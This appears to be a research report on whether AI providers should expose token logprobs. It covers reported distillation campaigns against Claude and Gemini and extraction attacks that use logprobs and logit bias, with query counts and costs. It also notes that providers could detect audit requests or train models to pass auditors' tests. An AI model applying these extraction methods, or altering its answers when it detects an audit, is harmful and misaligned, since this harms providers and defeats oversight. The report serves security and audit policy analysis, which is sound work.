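In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini models the same month. Anthropic published further figures in September, after finding campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The table gives Anthropic's minimum estimates of how many exchanges with Claude were involved. The February report doesn't say how long each campaign lasted, so the two columns don't show a rate of growth.

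| Company | Reported in February | Reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

The US government made similar accusations. In April, White House official Michael Kratsios said that copying lets foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names six companies and calls distillation the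 core of their development strategy.

The accusations remain contested. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba didn't immediately respond to a request for comment. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these companies and cites the campaigns in support of export controls on chips.

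Anthropic's accounts describe companies collecting Claude's written answers and the reasoning it writes before answering, with no sign that they used logprobs. One company sent more than 12,000 requests just to test ways of extracting that reasoning. Anthropic reports that, in its own research, distillation substantially improved models' coding, reasoning and agentic skills with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, though it gives no figures. Text alone therefore seems to be enough for large-scale copying.

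The evidence is less clear for other companies' models. The agencies' advisory lists GPT-4o among the copied models, and GPT-4o can return logprobs, so a competitor could have saved them along with the text. The advisory's summary mentions the extraction of reasoning, but not whether anyone used probabilities.

Some competitors buy records of conversations with a model instead of querying it themselves. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that resells access to American models at 70% to 90% below the official price, funded partly by selling records of customers' requests and the models' responses. Uren doubts that government action will have much effect, because many ordinary users also pay for this access. Hiding logprobs wouldn't stop this either, because competitors can train on the text of the conversations alone.

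Copying also matters for safety. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body, warns that copying can reproduce a model's abilities without its safety measures. OpenAI gave a House committee the same warning, according to Taipei Times (2026), and mentioned misuse in biology and chemistry. This is plausible, since a competitor chooses which answers to train on and can leave out the refusals, and filters outside the model aren't copied. But both warnings come from companies that would benefit from restrictions on copying, and neither compares the copies' safety with that of the originals.

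Efforts to stop copying could also mislead auditors. The agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected copiers. An auditor who sends thousands of similar requests could be mistaken for a copier and receive altered answers without knowing it.

### Do the benefits outweigh the harms?

Finlayson and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the benefits of their methods outweigh the harms to providers. They argued that customers who can detect changes to a model have more reason to trust its provider. Knowing the hidden dimension doesn't let a competitor rebuild the output layer's exact weights or improve its own model. Their methods make it more efficient to copy a model or recover hidden prompts, but both threats were already known. They therefore saw no need for providers to change their APIs.

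However, efficiency can determine whether an attack happens at all. If logprobs cut the cost of a task from $16,000 to $400, many more people can afford it. Carlini and colleagues had known about their attack since 2020, but didn't see a use for it until they realised in 2023 that it worked on commercial APIs. It worked only because a few providers let users set logit biases. The researchers concluded that companies should design APIs with security in mind, and that more practical attacks were probably coming.

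The campaigns reported in 2026 support Finlayson and colleagues' view on copying, because the copying that Anthropic describes relied on text, and withholding logprobs would have done little to prevent it. Copying can still do harm. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues wrote that distilling a competitor's model generally cost no less than training one's own, but the US agencies now say that it greatly shortens development and lowers its cost.

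Their judgement is harder to apply to refusals, because they weighed only the harms to providers. If logprobs help someone get dangerous instructions, other people may suffer the harm, and greater trust between a company and its customers doesn't compensate them. Auditors can also detect many changes from text alone, so the benefit of public logprobs is only what they add to that. For a capable model with flat refusals and weak filters, the 2024 argument doesn't show that this added benefit is worth the risk.

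## What do providers expose, and what reasons have they given?

OpenAI and Google used to offer logprobs on their leading models but have dropped them from most newer ones. Anthropic doesn't return them. The best-documented reason for any restriction is the extraction method that researchers disclosed in 2023, but the companies responded to it with much narrower restrictions than the later withdrawals.

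### The disclosure of 2023

OpenAI added logprobs to its chat interface on 15 December 2023, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Its developer guide, published five days later, listed a limit of five tokens per position, which OpenAI later raised to 20.

In November 2023, Carlini and colleagues developed a method for recovering part of a model by combining logprobs with logit bias. They notified the vulnerable services in December. After a standard 90-day waiting period, Google changed its API, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024.

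If the full 90 days had passed by 3 March 2024, OpenAI had received the warning by 4 December 2023, before it added logprobs to chat. This suggests that it saw the combination of logprobs and logit bias as the problem, rather than logprobs alone, although the people who launched the feature may not have known about the warning.

Google and OpenAI both limited requests that use logprobs and logit bias together. Carlini and colleagues write that these limits made their method considerably more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic wasn't vulnerable because it had never offered logit bias. The researchers also disclosed the method to several companies that weren't vulnerable, because a variant of it might have worked on their services.

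OpenAI's changelog doesn't mention the restriction. Its only entries for March 2024 are from the 14th and the 29th, and both concern other features. Most public information about why the two companies acted therefore comes from the researchers.

### Do OpenAI's logprobs leave anything out?

Some users believe that OpenAI also changed the logprobs it returns. One user in the forum thread *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens* claims that logit bias no longer affects them. The user also claims that OpenAI leaves out special tokens, such as the one that starts a call to an outside tool, and rescales the other probabilities to compensate. OpenAI's developer guides don't confirm either claim.

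The user's test doesn't show whether the API calculates logprobs before or after applying a logit bias, because the API didn't apply the bias at all. The user asked a model to pick a type of document and set a bias of −100 against "blog", which should have banned it. The API still reported a probability of 32% for "blog", and the model chose "blog" when the user asked for it directly. The user later reported that logit bias did work on requests that left temperature and top_p, a related sampling setting, at their defaults.

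If special tokens are left out and the other probabilities are rescaled, as claimed, the reported probabilities would be too high, but the ratios between them would be correct. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.30 for a special token, 0.49 for "Sorry", 0.07 for "Sure" and 0.14 for everything else. Leaving out the special token and dividing the rest by 0.70 would give 0.70 for "Sorry" and 0.10 for "Sure". "Sorry" would still be seven times as likely as "Sure", so a refusal margin based on the natural log of that ratio would still be 1.95. But an auditor using the reported 0.10 would overestimate the chance of a response opening with "Sure" by 43%.

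Sampling could test the claim. If it is true, about 70 of 1,000 responses in this example would begin with "Sure", instead of the 100 that the logprobs imply. The thread doesn't include such a test.

### OpenAI's reasoning models

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* reports that none of OpenAI's reasoning models had returned logprobs since then. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* confirms that GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions return an error if a request includes logprobs.

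Some later GPT-5 models were a partial exception. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 have a setting called reasoning effort, which controls how much hidden reasoning the model writes before it answers. They accept requests for logprobs only when reasoning effort is set to "none". This was the default for both models, so users could request logprobs without changing the setting.

In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user tested several models with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five tokens per position. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned one, but gave a server error when the user asked for more. Another user later got a request for 20 to work on GPT-5.4, but the same request failed on GPT-5.4 mini. The errors look like faults rather than a policy, because the API has a separate message for models that don't allow logprobs.

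*GPT-5.1/5.2* describes another gap, which affected structured outputs, a feature that makes the model answer in a fixed format. In its example, GPT-5.1 returned logprobs for nine tokens without structured outputs and an empty list with them. GPT-4.1 returned logprobs in both cases.

With GPT-6, OpenAI removed the exception from its most capable models. Its *Changelog* states that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, supports neither logprobs nor the "none" setting. According to *Using GPT-6*, the cheaper GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra can still run without reasoning, and developers have to remove logprobs only when reasoning is on. But GPT-6.1 Sol, released a week after GPT-6 Sol, always reasons. *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to omit logprobs for both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

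On GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, an auditor can measure a refusal margin only with reasoning off. The default reasoning effort is "medium", so the margin would describe a version of the service that many customers don't use. The GPT-6.2 models also don't let users set the temperature, so auditors can't replace logprobs with the text-only method of change detection, which needs a temperature near 0.

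Since June 2026, OpenAI has let developers get moderation scores for both the user's request and the model's response. A separate model produces these scores, so they don't show how close the main model came to refusing. In October, OpenAI launched the Decisions API, which returns answers of a fixed type and can do some of the classification that developers used logprobs for. Its changelog entries don't mention probabilities.

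### Google's changing support

Google sells access to Gemini mainly through Vertex AI, part of its cloud platform, and the Gemini API, which developers can try in Google AI Studio. The two have differed in their support for logprobs.

Google's support for logprobs was already uneven before it officially launched the feature. In the thread *Get logprobs at output token level*, one user reached a daily limit on requests with logprobs after three calls. Another got errors from several Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 models.

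Google officially introduced logprobs on Vertex AI on 16 July 2025. In the announcement, Dong wrote that developers could now see why Gemini chose one word over another, and that its reasoning was "no longer a black box". Users could request 1 to 20 alternatives per position.

Three months later, users of the Gemini API began to get errors when they requested logprobs from Gemini 2.5 models. One user in the thread *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* dated the change to 24 October. Gemini 2.0 Flash still returned logprobs, and another user got them from Gemini 2.5 Pro by switching to Vertex AI. Nobody in the thread had found an announcement of the change.

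Vertex AI then stopped returning logprobs for Gemini 3. The thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, which was online by April 2026, reports that preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had returned them until the day of the post. One user added that Gemini 2.5 had just stopped returning them too. The earlier account that Google withdrew logprobs starting with Gemini 3.0 Pro is therefore right about the outcome but omits the period when the previews still returned them.

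In August 2026, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that neither model returned logprobs on Vertex AI or in AI Studio, but that Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The Gemini 2.5 failure reported in the spring must therefore have been temporary or limited to some users. A reply calls this "WAI" ("working as intended") and confirms that Gemini 3 models no longer return logprobs. The reply reads like a message from Google staff, but it gives no reason for the change.

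Google's newer Interactions API may not offer logprobs for any model. *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* reports finding no settings for them.

### Anthropic, xAI and Moonshot

Anthropic has a compatibility layer that lets developers use software written for OpenAI's API with Claude. In September 2025, Anthropic's documentation listed the logprobs setting as "ignored". A Chinese version of the documentation from June 2026, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the logprobs field in the response as always empty. A request for logprobs therefore succeeds but returns none. Neither page explains why.

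xAI's Grok models have been more open. Chauvin and colleagues included xAI in their monitoring in 2025, so at least some of its models returned logprobs then. In March 2026, the documentation of Pydantic, which makes software for building AI applications, included settings for requesting logprobs from Grok, both for the chosen token and for the most likely alternatives. This shows that xAI's own software accepted such requests, but not that every Grok model answered them.

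A search found no documentation of logprobs in the API for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model's weights are public, so Moonshot's API settings matter less to an auditor than those for a closed model.

The table shows the latest information found for each company's models as of early December 2026.

| Model | Logprobs | Date of evidence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
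| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | No | November 2026 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Autumn 2026 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Only with reasoning off | Autumn 2026 | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 | Unknown | – | No statement found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | August 2026 | User's report and a reply, in J_Kvt's thread |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | August 2026 | User's report, J_Kvt |
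| Claude, through the compatibility layer | No | June 2026 | Anthropic |
| Grok | Settings exist, but support by model is unclear | March 2026 | Pydantic |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Unknown for Moonshot's API, but the weights are public | – | No statement found |

The Claude entry relies on a June page that predates Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Nothing suggests that Anthropic changed its policy for that model, but the page is too old to confirm that the policy stayed the same.

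### How many services return logprobs?

The best available count is still the 2025 survey by Chauvin and colleagues, in which 23% of reachable OpenRouter endpoints returned logprobs. It conflicts with a July 2026 claim that most commercial APIs show only the chosen token's logprob, since at most 23% of the endpoints could do so. The claim could be true of a narrower group, such as the services that return any logprobs, but the documented interfaces don't support that either. OpenAI's and Google's both accept requests for the logprobs of up to 20 tokens per position, and the OpenAI models that returned only one in users' tests appear to have been faulty.

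Most services return no logprobs, and those that do often return several per position. Ellis and colleagues studied an API that returns only the chosen token's logprob. That case is a useful test of how little access an outsider needs, but it isn't typical.

The 23% figure gives every endpoint equal weight, so an open model offered by ten hosting companies counts ten times, while a closed model with far more users may count once. A gateway such as OpenRouter can also drop a setting before it reaches the provider, so direct customers might get logprobs that the survey missed. The survey also predates the changes to Gemini 3 and GPT-6, so the share of leading closed models that expose logprobs is probably lower now.

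### Documented and inferred reasons

Security is a documented reason only for the restrictions of early 2024. Those restrictions left logprobs available on their own. Google launched logprobs for Gemini more than a year later, so the 2023 disclosure doesn't explain why Google then withdrew them.

For OpenAI's newer models, the documented restriction on token probabilities applies to reasoning. An API error message quoted by a user reads "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" and includes no reason.

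OpenAI may want to protect the hidden reasoning, although 20 logprobs from one position would reveal little of it. The same rule also removes temperature and top_p, which don't report probabilities. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI wants to control how its reasoning models choose tokens and doesn't want to support these settings on them. Neither explanation has been confirmed.

The engineering work involved may be another reason to restrict logprobs, though this is also an inference. The model has to compute all its logits to choose a token, so calculating 20 logprobs takes little extra work. Returning them takes more, because a 500-token response would come with 10,000 logprobs and the text of each token. The provider also has to make logprobs work with its other features, and the users' reports about structured outputs and server errors suggest that this isn't easy. Google's daily limit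 on requests with logprobs may have been meant to control costs, but it would also have slowed anyone trying to extract information from a model.

Users often suspect that companies withhold logprobs to keep competitors from copying their models. In the thread about specific tokens, one user gives this as the reason OpenAI doesn't let customers choose which tokens' logprobs to see. This is plausible because a copy can learn more from probabilities than from text. In Google's case, the timing is ambiguous. Google reported a large attempt to copy Gemini in February 2026, and users noticed the loss of logprobs on Gemini 3 by April, but the first errors on Gemini 2.5 came months earlier. None of the companies' documents described here mention copying as a reason for withholding logprobs.

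### What breaks when logprobs disappear

Withdrawing logprobs also affects customers who use them for ordinary purposes. One OpenAI customer used them to judge the reliability of answers that an application drew from retrieved documents. After switching from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, the customer had to remove this check and asked other users for a replacement. A Gemini customer who had relied on logprobs in several important projects for almost a year described access as very inconsistent, with support moving back and forth between Google's two interfaces.

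The amount of warning providers give matters to developers. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra lacked logprobs on the day it released the model, so developers could stay on an older model while they looked for an alternative. Google's users, by contrast, report that code that worked one day failed the next on models they were already using. OpenAI can give much longer notice when it retires a whole model. In August 2026, it announced that its transcription model whisper-1 would shut down six months later.

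A missing value can do more damage than an error because it may go unnoticed, whereas an error would stop the program and alert the developer. Suppose a program sends an answer to a human reviewer whenever the model's confidence is below 90%. If the API returns an empty list and the program skips the check, every answer goes through without review.

When a provider withdraws logprobs, auditors can no longer compare new measurements with their earlier ones. After Vertex AI stopped returning logprobs, someone who had recorded refusal margins for the Gemini 3 Pro preview could no longer check whether they had changed. The auditor could count refusals in the text instead, but would need an earlier count for comparison, and it might be too late to collect one.

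## Which ways of limiting access keep the benefits?

A provider has many options between full access to logprobs and none. Each has different effects on developers who want confidence scores, auditors who want to measure refusals or detect changes in the model, and competitors who want to learn how it is built.

### Removing logprobs

Without logprobs, developers have to estimate confidence by sampling. If a model picks a label with 90% probability, 100 repeated calls give an estimate with a standard error of 3 percentage points, at 100 times the price of one call. Auditors can still count refusals, and they can detect changes to the model from its text output if the API lets them set the temperature near 0. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues used that method to detect a single step of fine-tuning with an AUROC of 0.87.

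Removing logprobs stops competitors from reading them directly and training on them. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) describes defences against copying a model from its logits as largely unexplored, so providers have few tested alternatives.

Users can still work out the width without logprobs if the API lets them set logit biases. Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers can't rely on the high cost of doing this to stop it. By their formula, for a width of 4,096, knowing the model's image cuts the calls needed for each further output from 800,000 to about 33,000. Anyone who has found the image can also publish it for others to reuse.

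They expect removing logit bias to work, but customers use logit bias to block unwanted words and steer the text. Text alone can also reveal a model's approximate size. Ellis and colleagues describe a 2026 method that estimates the number of parameters from how many obscure facts a model can state correctly.

### Separating logprobs from logit bias

Carlini and colleagues suggest rejecting any request that asks for both logprobs and logit bias. This makes their extraction method about ten times as expensive, and developers who use only one of the two settings lose nothing. In 2023, OpenAI applied a similar rule to requests that combined logprobs with "echo", a setting that returned the prompt along with the answer. The combination had given users the logprobs of their own text, so auditors lost a form of target scoring.

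A provider can also accept both logit bias and logprobs settings but calculate the logprobs before applying the bias. Carlini and colleagues report that OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the top logprobs after they disclosed their method, which supports the forum user's claim that the bias no longer changes the reported values. With this change, auditors can't use the bias to pull an unlikely token into the list and read its logprob, but they can still calculate a refusal margin from the tokens the API returns.

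Weaker limits on logit bias don't work as well. Carlini and colleagues designed a method for an API that returns one logprob and allows only biases of 0 or −1. The method still recovers one logit per call, though with about 6 bits of precision instead of 23.

They also suggest replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens, which would preserve one of its main uses. The provider would have to keep the list short or calculate logprobs before applying it. Otherwise, a user could ban the most likely tokens to see the next most likely ones.

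### Returning fewer numbers

Cutting the list from 20 tokens to five has little effect on confidence scores, which usually depend on the top one or two. Five can also be enough to detect large changes. In their 2025 survey, Chauvin and colleagues got five logprobs per position from Fireworks and Azure, eight from xAI and 20 from the other providers. Their monitoring still flagged nine suspected changes at Fireworks and two at Azure. A shorter list slows extraction only moderately. If logit bias still affects the logprobs, extraction takes about five times as many calls with a list of five as with a list of 20.

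An API that returns only the chosen token's logprob still supports simple confidence scores, but it makes refusals much harder to measure. In the earlier example of a borderline request, the auditor would see that "I" had a probability of 0.80, but not how much of the remaining 0.20 belonged to compliant openings. Ellis and colleagues' method can still roughly estimate the width from such an API, though at great expense.

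### Rounding

Rounding logprobs to one decimal place changes most probabilities by no more than about 5% of their value. A probability of 90% would come back as −0.1, or 90.5%. But every probability above about 95% would come back as 100%, so a developer could no longer accept only answers above 99%.

Rounding logprobs would defeat the test that infers a model's number format from 20 of them, because that test needs exact values. It probably wouldn't hide the model's width, which can be recovered despite larger errors than rounding introduces. Running the whole model at lower precision doesn't hide the width either. Carlini and colleagues compressed the open model LLaMA-7B to 8 and 4 bits and recovered the same width with the same number of queries.

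### Adding noise

Suppose a provider adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each logit. If the API draws new noise for every call, a user can send the same request 100 times and average the readings, which cuts the error to 0.1/√100 = 0.01. If the API always adds the same noise to the same request, all 100 readings contain the same error, and the average is still off by about 0.1.

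If the provider adds new noise to each reading, a change test needs more readings to detect a small shift. With 100 readings in each period, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.014, so a real shift of 0.02 in a token's logprob would be hard to tell from chance. With 1,000 readings in each period, the standard error is 0.0045, and the shift is clear. Noise that stays the same for each request largely cancels out because it affects both periods equally. It would cause a false alarm only if the provider changed how it generates the noise.

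A developer who makes one call to get a confidence score faces the same error whether the noise is redrawn on each call or fixed for each request. Repeating the call reduces the error only if the noise is redrawn. Auditors measuring refusals face a similar limit on any single request, but they can average over different requests. An error of 0.1 in each margin shrinks to 0.01 in the average over 100 requests, although the ranking of requests near the boundary stays unreliable.

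Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, tested how much noise it takes to hide the width of Mistral-7B, an open model with a width of 4,096. They collected outputs for 10,000 prompts and raised the logits of a random half of the tokens by a fixed amount. With an increase of 0.1, the singular values still dropped sharply at 4,096. With 0.5, they showed a visible bend there, and with 1.0, they showed no sign of the width.

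An increase of 1.0 would badly distort confidence scores. If a model gives one answer a probability of 90% and another 10%, the noise would change the 90% to 77% a quarter of the time and to 96% another quarter of the time. An increase of 0.1 would change it only to 89% or 91%, but the width would be easy to find.

Boyle and colleagues add the noise before the model picks a token, so it also affects the text. Raising a random quarter of the logits by 1.0 lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, from 57.8% to 54.6%. A second method, which stretches the logits without reordering the tokens and then adds noise, lowered the score only to 56.6% and left 94% of the 50 most likely tokens the same. But its KL divergence from the original probabilities was 3.27, compared with 0.09 for the simpler noise, so a developer could still use the ranking of the tokens but not their probabilities.

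Noise that is the same for every prompt doesn't hide the model's width, and independent noise stopped hiding it after about 40 repeats of each prompt. Boyle and colleagues therefore generate the noise from the model's hidden vector and a secret key, so that identical vectors always get identical noise.

On a commercial service, however, the hidden vector varies slightly between identical calls, and even a tiny difference produces unrelated noise, so users could average the noise away by repeating a call. Boyle and colleagues mention generating the noise from the text of the prompt instead, which would avoid this problem.

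### Limiting the number of requests

Volume limits can work because some uses of logprobs need far more calls than others. Checking a model for changes every hour takes 24 calls a day, and a refusal audit might take a few thousand in total. Carlini and colleagues needed up to 40 million queries to measure the width of one GPT-3.5 model, which would take up to 11 years with a limit of 10,000 logprob requests a day.

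But a network of 20,000 accounts, like the one Anthropic found, could do it in about five hours. The limit would also do little to stop someone from comparing the refusal margins of a few requests, and it would affect honest developers who classify millions of documents.

Carlini and colleagues also consider limiting the number of logit-bias requests for each prompt. With five logprobs per call, a limit of about 800 would hide widths above 4,096. The provider couldn't base the limit on the model's true width without revealing it. The provider would also have to store every prompt and combine records from different accounts, which creates privacy risks. Software that looks for suspicious patterns is another option, but attackers can often evade it.

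Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that any claim about a distillation defence should state how many queries an attacker can make, how much data they have and what the API lets them do. They studied a method that alters a model's outputs to make copying harder, and found that whether it counted as effective depended on these assumptions. *DistillGuard* (2026) treats volume limits and changes to the output as separate kinds of defence, and providers can combine the two.

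Technical limits can affect auditors too. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens per request to its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. This would raise the yearly cost of Chauvin and colleagues' method, at one request an hour, from $0.14 to about $1.70.

### Changing the output layer

A provider can also change the model so that its outputs no longer reveal its width. Carlini and colleagues describe splitting the output layer in two and placing a nonlinear function between the parts. This is inefficient, because for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the final matrix would need more than 10 billion entries, compared with about 410 million in an ordinary output layer with a width of 4,096.

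Faking a model's width takes far fewer resources. Carlini and colleagues added columns to the output layer of GPT-2 Small and multiplied them by random numbers, which made its width look like 1,024 instead of 768. They kept the added values small enough to have little effect on the model's predictions, so confidence scores and refusal margins should still work.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest training models whose outputs aren't confined to a low-dimensional space. Some existing models already meet this condition because they read and write individual bytes, which makes their vocabulary smaller than their width. Switching to such a model would fully block the extraction method, but it is the most expensive option because it requires training a new model. Auditors could also no longer identify a model by its image, the space of outputs it can produce.

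### Giving fuller access to vetted auditors

None of these restrictions can give auditors a precise refusal margin while hiding it from attackers, because both want the same number. A provider could instead give ordinary customers a short list of logprobs or none, and give approved auditors longer lists, target scoring and working logit biases.

Carlini and colleagues' study of OpenAI's models is a small example of access by permission. The researchers studied the only five models for which they had permission in advance, and they deleted the data afterwards. Withholding the widths of two models at OpenAI's request did little harm to a study of model extraction, but letting a company withhold a refusal rate would defeat the purpose of a safety audit.

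Rules about who qualifies for access can exclude useful people. A provider might require auditors to show that they can't answer their question from text alone, that they can keep the data secure, and that they don't work for a competitor. The last condition would have excluded most of Carlini's team, who worked at Google DeepMind.

Logging every request and returned logprob would help a provider trace leaks and notice attempts to copy the model. The provider would also see which tests the auditor uses and could train the model to pass them. An outside body could hold the logs and open them only if there were signs of misuse.

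The computing for an audit can cost very little. At the GPT-4.1 prices Chauvin and colleagues used, 10,000 requests with 100 input tokens and 20 output tokens each would cost $5.40. Staff time costs far more. An auditor who depends on the provider for fees and future work has a reason to avoid criticising it, so providers could instead pay into a shared fund and let a regulator or another outside body assign the auditors.

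If the provider chooses the auditor, a contract signed before testing can protect some of the auditor's independence. It could let the auditor choose the tests, guarantee access until the work is finished and allow publication without approval, except for a short list of trade secrets. The auditor could also state publicly who paid and which tests the provider refused. These terms wouldn't stop the provider from choosing an auditor it expects to be lenient, so it is safer for an outside body to assign one.

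### Proving that outputs are genuine

Even a vetted auditor has to trust that the API returns the model's real logprobs, and customers have to trust that they get the model the auditor tested. Cryptographic proofs could reduce the need for this trust. They start with a commitment, a short code that ties the provider to one set of weights without revealing them.

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, propose a system that checks a random sample of requests:

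1. The provider publishes a commitment to its model.
2. While answering requests, it also commits to the logits behind each token.
3. The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and asks for proofs after receiving the answers.
4. The provider proves how far its logits were from those the committed model would produce at full precision. Small differences fit ordinary rounding, while large ones suggest a different or heavily compressed model.

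Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test catches only 1% of the dishonest answers. Each request has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider, so about 3,000 requests give a 95% chance of catching it. Guo and colleagues report that their system slows the service by only about 1%. But the system assumes that cheating is common and that the provider can't recognise the auditor's requests, so a provider that altered only its answers to obvious safety tests could escape detection.

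*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) is designed to let anyone check a single answer without seeing the weights, hidden prompt or hidden reasoning. Producing one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU. At the default settings, the system accepts an answer even if just under half of its tokens break the model's sampling rule. Lowering that limit to 10% would require about 6.6 times as much computation per proof. The first version doesn't cover logprobs, so it couldn't confirm the ones an auditor uses.

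Other methods are faster but have different requirements. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that adds less than 1% to the running time of LLaMA2. Special hardware can also certify which program ran, but users have to trust the chipmaker. Guo and colleagues report an overhead of about 20% for this approach on Nvidia's H100 chips.

Anyone with an open model's weights, or an auditor who has a closed model's weights, can also check the provider's output by rerunning the model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a method that compares top-k logprobs from the provider's run with those from the verifier's. *DiFR* (2025) compares the chosen tokens instead, and 300 tokens were enough to detect compression to 4 bits almost perfectly.

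Customers of a closed model can't run any of these checks without the provider's help. *From Models to Services* (2026) points out that, on their own, they can only compare the model's current answers statistically with its past ones. Proofs would be most useful alongside vetted access. An auditor could test the committed model in depth, and customers could use later proofs to confirm that they were getting the same model.

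### How the options compare

The table shows how each restriction affects four uses of logprobs. The entries for architecture extraction are based mainly on the experiments above, while many of the others are inferences from how each method works.

| Restriction | Confidence scoring | Change detection | Refusal measurement | Architecture extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove logprobs but keep logit bias | Needs repeated sampling | Works from text at a temperature near 0 | Needs counting | Possible at about ten times the cost |
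| Remove both | Needs repeated sampling | Works from text at a temperature near 0 | Needs counting | No known way to find the exact width |
| Return only the chosen token's logprob, without logit bias | Works for the chosen answer | Works with less information per call | Gives only a loose limit | Rough estimate for over $200,000 |
| Return five tokens instead of 20 | Works | Works for large changes | Works best near the boundary | About five times as many calls, if logit bias affects logprobs |
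| Round to one decimal place | Can't separate values above 95% | May miss very small changes | Works near the boundary | Probably still possible with logit bias |
| Add new noise to every call | Needs repeated calls if the noise is large | Needs more readings | Needs more readings | Possible after averaging |
| Add large noise that is fixed for each prompt | Unreliable | Works if the noise stays the same | Unreliable for single requests | Blocked in tests |
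| Reject requests that combine logprobs and logit bias | Works | Works | Works for the listed tokens | Possible at about ten times the cost |
| Limit the number of requests | Restricts large customers | Works | Works for small audits | Slower, unless the user has many accounts |
| Change the output layer | Works | Works, but may lose the image as an identifier | Works | Blocked or misled |
| Give logprobs and logit bias only to vetted auditors | Other developers need repeated sampling | Others have to use text | Works for auditors, with target scoring if offered | Limited to approved users |
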